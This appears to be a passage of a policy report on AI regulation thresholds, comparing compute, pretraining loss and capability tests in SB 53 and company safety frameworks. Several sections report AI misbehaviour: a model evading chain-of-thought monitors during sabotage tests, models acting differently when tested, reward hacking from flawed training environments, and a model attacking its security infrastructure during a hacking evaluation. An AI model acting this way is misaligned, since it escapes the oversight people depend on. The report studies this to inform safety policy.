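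The first report is due on 1 January 2027, fifteen months after the governor signed SB 53. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen almost fourfold by then, before the legislature has begun to debate a change. The department also stopped taking public input on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face hack and six months before McCandlish's disclosure. The governor's separate review may make up for some of this. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly with the legislature from January, but his published priorities are standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown powers rather than the compute figure.

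The law tells the department what criteria to consider, and several of them favor compute. Developers should be able to find out early, if possible before training, whether the law applies to them, and the rule should be simple. Compute does well on both. Outsiders should also be able to verify who is covered, and compute does badly on this as long as companies keep their totals secret.

Secrecy also makes it hard to know when an update is needed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. But the law generates little evidence about models below its threshold, including evidence that the threshold is too high. California learned about the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations because Anthropic chose to disclose this publicly.

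Some risks would remain at any threshold. The Carnegie Endowment noted that SB 53 would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, even though tests by the U.S. government's AI standards center had found them far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar American models. A lower threshold could bring DeepSeek under the law, but the danger comes from weak safeguards, which have little to do with training compute.

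### The opposite error

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Orrick warned in 2025 that cheaper computing and continued investment would push more models over California's threshold and extend the law beyond the frontier. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 developers would have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They expected the number of new models above these thresholds to grow each year. By contrast, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

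It is too early to say whether they were right. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, so the total would have to grow by roughly 40% to 95% a year to reach their range. The forecast for 10^26 now looks less secure, because it depends on outside estimates of training compute, and McCandlish's disclosure suggests that those estimates were too high for at least one leading developer. If other developers can also advance the frontier with smaller training runs, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expected, and more models below it will be capable enough to matter.

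Covering too many models is also a less serious error than missing some under the state laws, because their revenue test exempts small developers from the heavier duties. The EU has no such test, so a growing number of covered models is a bigger burden there.

The two errors also grow at different speeds. At the rate Heim and Koessler cited, cheaper hardware takes seven years to cut the price of a 10^26 run tenfold. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a tenfold cut takes only 2.1 years. A regulator who raises the threshold just to limit the number of covered companies would therefore worsen the faster-growing problem, which is powerful models that fall below the threshold.

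### Drift or disruption?

These misses look like ordinary drift. The Claude models below 10^26 were the same kind of system as before, made with less compute. In Christensen's terms, they were a sustaining innovation. They came from one of the leaders, which sold them to its usual customers, and some were among the best available. They did not start out as inferior products in a neglected market, as disruptive innovations do.

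Heim and Koessler anticipated this problem, listing falling compute requirements among the threats to their own proposal, and California's legislature ordered a yearly review because it expected the definition to become outdated. The closest precedent is the American limit on computer exports, which officials had to keep raising as ordinary machines improved. The AI threshold has to move down instead. Export officials also had six-month industry forecasts of what was coming, and California has no equivalent.

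If drift were the only problem, compute would still rank models correctly, but it may no longer do so across companies. Suppose one developer's methods are three times as efficient as a rival's. A model it trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like a rival's model trained with 2.4 × 10^26. SB 53 would not cover that model, but it would cover a weaker one that the rival trained with 1.2 × 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would cover both, but a regulator who ranked them by compute would still put the weaker model first.

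## What did the rise of reasoning models reveal about input metrics?

Lowering a compute threshold can make up for more efficient training, at least for a while. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, need a different correction because much of their ability comes from sources that early advocates of thresholds had treated as minor. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed publicly about which number best tracks progress in AI.

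### How a model improves without a better base

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes out its working in a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can build on partial results instead of answering in one go. RL makes this working more useful. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through RL to split hard steps into simpler ones, notice its own mistakes and change approach when the current one was failing.

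On AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. In programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly both with the amount of compute OpenAI used for RL and with the time the trained model spent thinking.

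Using more compute on each answer can raise a model's score without further training. When o1 tried each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it solved 83% of them. When a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts, o1 solved 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 for programming and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, the same number human contestants had, it ranked in the 49th percentile. With the same parameters and 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold-medal threshold.

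Repetition helps when someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.98^100). In a programming contest, the judges' tests show which answer is right. Someone trying to break into a computer can also tell whether an attempt worked, so inference compute matters for at least one of the dangers the state laws address. Repetition helps less with an essay, because there is no such test for it.

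Test scores in general rose faster from about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. One of the four measures in that analysis, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training had not focused on.

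### What the laws count

The state laws count RL toward the 10^26 threshold, and the EU's recital covers methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, a description that fits RL. The problem is that the laws count an operation spent on RL the same as one spent on pretraining.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, shows why this matters. Suppose Meta had added an RL run in which the model wrote a trillion tokens of attempted solutions. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more:

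RL compute ≈ 8 × (405 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total would rise to 4.1 × 10^25, an increase of less than 9%. If the RL worked as well as it did for o1, the model would become far better at mathematics but get barely closer to the American threshold. Larger RL runs would add more to the total, but the total still wouldn't measure how much each operation improved the model's capabilities.

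Inference compute, which the laws leave out, would be hard to add to the same total. If the Llama model made a thousand attempts at one problem and wrote 100,000 tokens each time, it would use about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of its training compute, which is too little to matter to the total. Counting the compute used for every user's questions would add far more, but it would measure the model's popularity. If the model wrote a billion answers a day of 1,000 tokens each, its inference compute would match its training compute in about seven weeks without the model becoming any more capable. The amount of compute one person can put into one task is a better guide to risk, and it depends partly on that person's budget.

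A developer can also use inference for training by having one model write training data for another. The EU's recital counts the compute used to generate this synthetic data, while California's definition doesn't mention it.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. He also cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall", a view that has held up less well than his warning.

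### OpenAI's case for pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. In his view, the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Pretraining loss falls somewhere between an input and a test of the finished product. Unlike a compute threshold, it reflects gains in pretraining efficiency, because a more efficient method reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

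Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate log-perplexity, the version that OpenAI reports. At each position in a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results. OpenAI measured this on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o's log-perplexity of 0.904 means that it gave the correct token a probability of about 40% on average (e^−0.904, a geometric average). An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 had a log-perplexity of 0.732, which corresponds to a probability of about 48%.

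*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. In the same passage, he predicts that models will become harder to audit and will more often recognize when they are being tested. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

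机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, gives other reasons to measure loss. Loss summarizes many abilities in one number and doesn't top out as easily as a benchmark. A developer can also measure it before RL begins. Pachocki hopes it will give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test, which no list of specific tests can do. The warning would be vague, though. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

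Pachocki himself named four weaknesses, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Losses are hard to compare between companies. They are far removed from the kind of test results people can act on. They leave out progress made after pretraining. And nobody knows how low loss can go.

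The comparison problem looks the easiest to solve. Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 76. If one company divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they will report losses of 0.76 and 0.58 per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared dataset for all companies.

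### A limit that stops the weaker model

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most serious is one that Pachocki had already conceded, that loss doesn't register what RL adds. Kaplan made the size of the omission clear by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures as 机器之心 gives them, with a hypothetical limit that bars any model whose loss is below 0.89:

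| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Result under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scored 12 points higher. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the comparison. A different limit wouldn't help, because any limit strict enough to stop o3 would also stop GPT-4.5.

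Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. (Anthropic measured loss on different text, so its figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's.) Loss and index scores are only loosely related even among the 2026 models, whose losses did fall. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the index rose by nearly the same amount, 4.8 points.

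Anthropic calculated the scores, testing Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public one. That might distort a comparison between the companies, but it is less of a problem when comparing GPT-4.5 with o3, since OpenAI made both. The example only shows that a limit based on loss alone would fail, and Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too.

The long-run effect of a limit on loss is also unclear. GPT-4.5 never received the kind of reasoning training that produced o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how strong that training would have made it. If RL achieves more when it starts from a better base model, a limit on loss would eventually hold back finished models too. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much further progress in RL depends on better pretraining. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for RL to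 produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems despite the limit.

### How companies might respond to a limit

Kaplan's second objection is a case of Goodhart's law. A developer could raise its measured loss without weakening the final model, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or by training partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. As 机器之心 reports the argument, this would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. But a developer could lower its score on an index of finished models only by making a worse product or lying about it.

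In an extreme example from the AI Futures Project, a model that never predicted the letter "Z" would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that immediately. Larsen and colleagues worry more about subtler changes, some of which a company might make for legitimate reasons, and conclude that auditors would need to read the training code and data. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score if it wanted to. Kaplan's point about cost seems right for a binding limit, but it is a much weaker objection to publishing loss figures for information, since a company gains little by making its own pretraining look bad.

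His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier RL on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks with a rule for awarding points. A badly designed rule can teach a model to pursue the score rather than the intended result, and the company says flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. It also ran an automated audit of four models that had gone through the same later training, with lower scores meaning less misaligned behavior. Scores fell as the base models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

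Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was in a test, which may be part of why it behaved well. There is also evidence against Kaplan's view. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. He thinks restricting pretraining while leaving RL unrestricted is the bigger risk.

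The AI Futures Project also worries about what it calls overhang. Under a limit on loss, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them fully. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because a temporary delay is usually worth having and developers can add other limits later, though they think it is worse than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan also wants to keep using loss, as an early warning alongside measures of the finished model. So the dispute is mainly about how much to rely on loss.

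### Pretraining speeds up again

OpenAI's figures help explain why so many people thought pretraining had little more to offer. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning. Someone who tracked only loss during those years would have missed most of that progress.

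Then loss began to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend. If the November model improved at the new rate, it would enter Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.7 in two and a half to four months:

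(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years; (0.732 − 0.68) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.33 years

At the old rate, it would take between about one and a half and two and a half years.

Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster, though the change is smaller. It fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at a rate of about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, counting an unreleased model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks the contrast between the companies is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

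This suggests a less exciting explanation for the break in OpenAI's curve. In a LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep decline is largely catch-up and should slow once OpenAI has used the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new method produces fewer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so an uncorrected figure would hide some early progress and exaggerate the later break. These measurement problems don't fully account for the 2026 decline, since it continued across several models after the change.

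Capability indexes show no matching acceleration in 2026. METR published a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. A model's test score depends on how well it predicts each token and how much it gains from writing more tokens. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models, and the indexes let a model use many tokens. An index could therefore rise steadily even if the improvement came first from better use of long reasoning and later from a better base model.

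If METR is right, the steady index hid an improvement in the base model, which matters for safety because a better base model can do more without reasoning in the open. Loss was a poor guide to overall capability during the rise of reasoning models, but it still provides information that the newer indexes don't. A regulator who had dropped loss as obsolete in 2025 would have lost the clearest sign of this improvement.

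### A new method from the established leaders

Reasoning models fit disruption theory poorly. From the day it appeared, o1 beat GPT-4o on most of the usual measures, whereas a disruptive product starts out worse on them. Testers preferred GPT-4o for some writing tasks, but this is a minor exception. OpenAI, the company with the best-known existing product, developed o1 and offered it to the same users, rather than a newcomer bringing a cheaper substitute from a neglected market. In Christensen's terms, o1 was a radical sustaining innovation, like thin-film heads in disk drives.

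The measures that didn't reflect o1's advantage also differed from those in Christensen's cases. Minicomputer makers bought drives by capacity and cost per megabyte, whereas nobody chose an AI model for its pretraining loss. The improvement was immediately visible to customers and in benchmark scores. Henderson and Clark's idea of architectural innovation fits o1 better, because pretrained networks, RL and step-by-step reasoning all existed before o1, and OpenAI found a much better way to combine them. Even so, it was established companies that understood the new combination.

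The companies didn't all benefit at the same time. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), separated the Epoch index by company and found that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. Others attribute that later change to AI systems helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same gain from RL arriving late. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is some evidence against this, since it scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor in February 2025 at an unchanged loss, though a single model doesn't establish a trend. Either way, Anthropic caught up, as the theory predicts when existing customers want the new product.

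Reasoning models were an easy test for regulators because the new capability came from OpenAI, a company they already watched, which built on a familiar kind of model and announced the results itself. Even so, o3 ranked below GPT-4.5 on pretraining loss, and a count of training operations could not have shown how much reinforcement learning had added. Regulators would have had much less evidence if a small or secretive developer had found a comparable method.

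## Would capability tests catch a system that works differently?

When OpenAI added heavy reinforcement learning to its models, pretraining loss hardly moved, but scores on tests of the finished models rose sharply. That supports the capability triggers in the leading companies' safety policies. In principle, a capability trigger works for any system that has the dangerous capability, however its developer built it. But the companies designed the tests behind those triggers for language models, and a different kind of system could score badly on them and still be dangerous.

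### From a named danger to a safeguard

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same steps. Each names a danger, describes the level of ability that would make it serious, tests its models for that ability and chooses safeguards to match. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but the company still used the framework to classify a new model in September.

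| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Example of a threshold | The system significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon of catastrophic potential | The model gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale |
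| Tests | Not specified in advance; the company argues its case from the evidence | Automated tests with preset pass marks, then expert "deep dives" where needed | "Early warning evaluations", with alerts meant to come before the critical level |
| Timing | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models | Before each covered release, and sometimes during development | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again after a substantial change |
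| Safeguards | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, security for the parameters | At the "High" level, safeguards before release; at "Critical", during development too | Security for the parameters, and a written safety case before release |

OpenAI's trigger for biological weapons shows the steps in more detail. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. They check whether the model can supply useful information, such as how to fix a failing laboratory process, and whether it can use tools, such as to order materials online. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. If the scores reach a preset mark, a group of OpenAI leaders can declare that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as a study in a real laboratory. A model at the High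 level needs safeguards against misuse before it is released. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

The companies leave themselves a lot of discretion. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on detailed arguments instead. That could help with an unfamiliar system, because Anthropic wouldn't be limited to an old list of tests, but it also makes the outcome depend on the company's own judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of DeepMind's policy, also objects to the policy's reliance on internal judgment. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that OpenAI's document gives no details of the capability tests.

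### How Astra reached the top level

The best evidence for capability triggers comes from August 2026, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

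OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in further testing, experts set the model to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It built an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results led OpenAI to conclude on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, with restrictions on its most advanced hacking abilities.

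The Critical threshold refers only to what a model can do. A model meets it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. A system that learned in a completely different way would also meet the threshold if it could do the same things, whether its developer had used 10^23 FLOP or 10^27. For hacking, testers can have a system attempt the dangerous task itself on real software, so the test comes very close to measuring the harm.

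OpenAI was also able to act before it was certain, which a rule requiring proof of a dangerous ability would not have allowed. But it was better at detection than preparation. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, with Astra close to that level or past it, OpenAI was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

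### What the tests take for granted

The thresholds describe abilities in general terms, but a company has to turn them into particular tasks. In the tests that OpenAI describes, a model has to answer questions posed in words or use software. A narrow scientific model that works only with protein sequences or chemical structures may be unable to do either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would score zero on a written virology exam because it can't read the questions. A similar system that could work out how to make a virus spread more easily would also score zero, so the exam wouldn't detect that ability.

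General benchmarks wouldn't detect such a model either. Google DeepMind uses them, along with a model's size, origin and type of data, to help decide whether a new version needs a full assessment. It can also choose to check models that are not at the frontier, but someone would have to think of doing so. A university laboratory that built the model might have no safety policy. Biologists would choose the model for its accuracy in the laboratory, and their demand could keep it improving while it still scored zero on the usual tests. Of the systems that capability tests could miss, this one fits Christensen's pattern most closely.

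The wording of the thresholds is less of a problem. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the AI system in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. A narrow design tool might well meet that threshold if a competent team used it. Anthropic would have to test the team and the tool together to find out.

Testers also need to know how to get the best performance out of a system. Anthropic (2026) reports that in its policy's first year, some tests of its own language models left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. Nobody would have a list of such techniques for a new type of system. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies address how often to test, but only seven whose policies address how to draw out a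 model's full ability.

Another assumption is that the model stays the same after testing. Google DeepMind checks for changes in capability when a training run ends, but a system that kept learning from its users would have no such moment. Suppose it scored 20% below a danger level on the day of the test and then improved by 2% a week. It would reach that level in about 11 weeks:

0.8 × 1.02^t = 1, so t = ln 1.25 / ln 1.02 ≈ 11.3 weeks

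Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so a system that learned in use could cross a capability threshold before the next one. If each customer's copy learned from different work, a test of one copy would also be weak evidence about the others. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model, which is a milder version of the same problem. Google DeepMind watches for incidents after release. Both precautions would help with a system that learned in use, but neither requires the company to retest it by a set time.

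Anthropic's early policy also depended on smooth progress. It called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence and had relied on rough estimates in one area. It considered the risk small because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reason would no longer hold if a new method brought a sudden jump. Companies can adapt their policies, however. In 2025 OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning let it release better models with less additional training, and it turned to automated tests that it could run more often.

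Testing one model at a time can understate what a group can do. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. Working alone, the model succeeds in about 11% of attempts (0.8^10). If a second copy catches every mistake and the first gets one more try at each step, the success rate per step rises to 96% and the pair completes the task about 66% of the time (0.96^10). Real checkers miss some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice, but it requires no change to the model. Large teams of agents could go further by dividing up the work. OpenAI's framework covers agentic systems as well as single models. Google DeepMind expects faster AI research to come from systems of models built into workflows "rather than the model alone", which is a good reason to test the whole system.

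The companies also depend on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor. If a system reasoned in internal numbers without writing its reasoning down, these monitors could check only its actions. This is already becoming a problem for language models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a network's internal activity and don't need readable text, but a very different network would need new ones. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which makes any test result harder to trust.

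### Dangers that nobody chose to test

The most serious assumption is that the companies have thought of the right dangers. Google DeepMind bases its critical levels on the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can build or adopt a test that closely follows the risk. This rule is practical, because a threshold that nobody can measure is hard to enforce, but it gives the most attention to dangers that suit testing. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a less demanding "research" category partly because studying the subject fully requires access to classified information.

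The companies also list different dangers. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but Anthropic has no separate threshold for that ability. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 and handles it through other policies. These companies all make language models, yet they disagree about which dangers need a threshold. They will probably find it even harder to choose the right ones for an unfamiliar system.

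The Hugging Face hack exposed one such gap. It happened during ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can break into assigned targets. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original environment, while Astra never tried it.

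OpenAI partly foresaw this problem. Its 2025 framework warned that models able to get past isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But it put undermining safeguards in the research category, without a capability threshold of its own. OpenAI described the danger before measuring it, much as American officials understood computer clusters before they changed the export rules.

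### When the scores stop rising

Even for language models, a test loses much of its value once the models solve nearly every problem in it, which researchers call saturation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. If the next model also scores 100%, the test can't show whether that model is slightly better or ten times better. Some of the flaws might also have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination.

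OpenAI responded with a new version of the test, made from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Researchers had disclosed the flaws between June and August 2026, so Astra was less likely to have learned about them in training. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. But fresh tests tend to be small, which makes their results imprecise. If a model solves 10 of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73% (95% confidence interval).

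Harder tests can also hide progress in a new type of system that is still weak. Suppose such a system improves a hundredfold, from solving 0.01% of the tasks in a difficult test to solving 1%. It would still have an 82% chance of scoring zero on 20 tasks (0.99^20). A company that keeps only its hardest tests could therefore miss most of a disruptive new system's improvement. Older, easier tests would still be useful for such a system, even if every leading language model gets full marks on them.

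Once models saturate the easy tests, those tests can no longer clearly show that a model is below a threshold, so a company has to rely on experts or treat the model as if it might be dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold it then used for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic chose to write sabotage risk reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, even if they hadn't crossed the threshold.

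High scores may also be a poor guide to performance outside the test. Two models could get similar scores on an index of benchmarks and still differ considerably in open-ended work, where no answer is clearly right. This is a bigger problem for biological weapons than for hacking, because nobody can safely run the whole task and the companies have to rely on questions and partial laboratory studies.

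### Measuring the speed of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research avoids some of these problems because one way to meet it depends on how fast AI is improving, whatever kind of model is responsible. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, over at least three generations of models.

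Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of improvement into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

Anthropic's threshold requires much more than making each researcher twice as productive, a difference the company clarified in April 2026. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is higher still. It requires either a superhuman research agent or AI that cuts the time between generations of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold while still far from OpenAI's.

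In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how much AI helped them, but METR considered this weak evidence because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. METR thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it automated the whole job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied on tests and internal monitoring that the public couldn't see.

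The next report, in August, stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of 2.

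Outside reviews followed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

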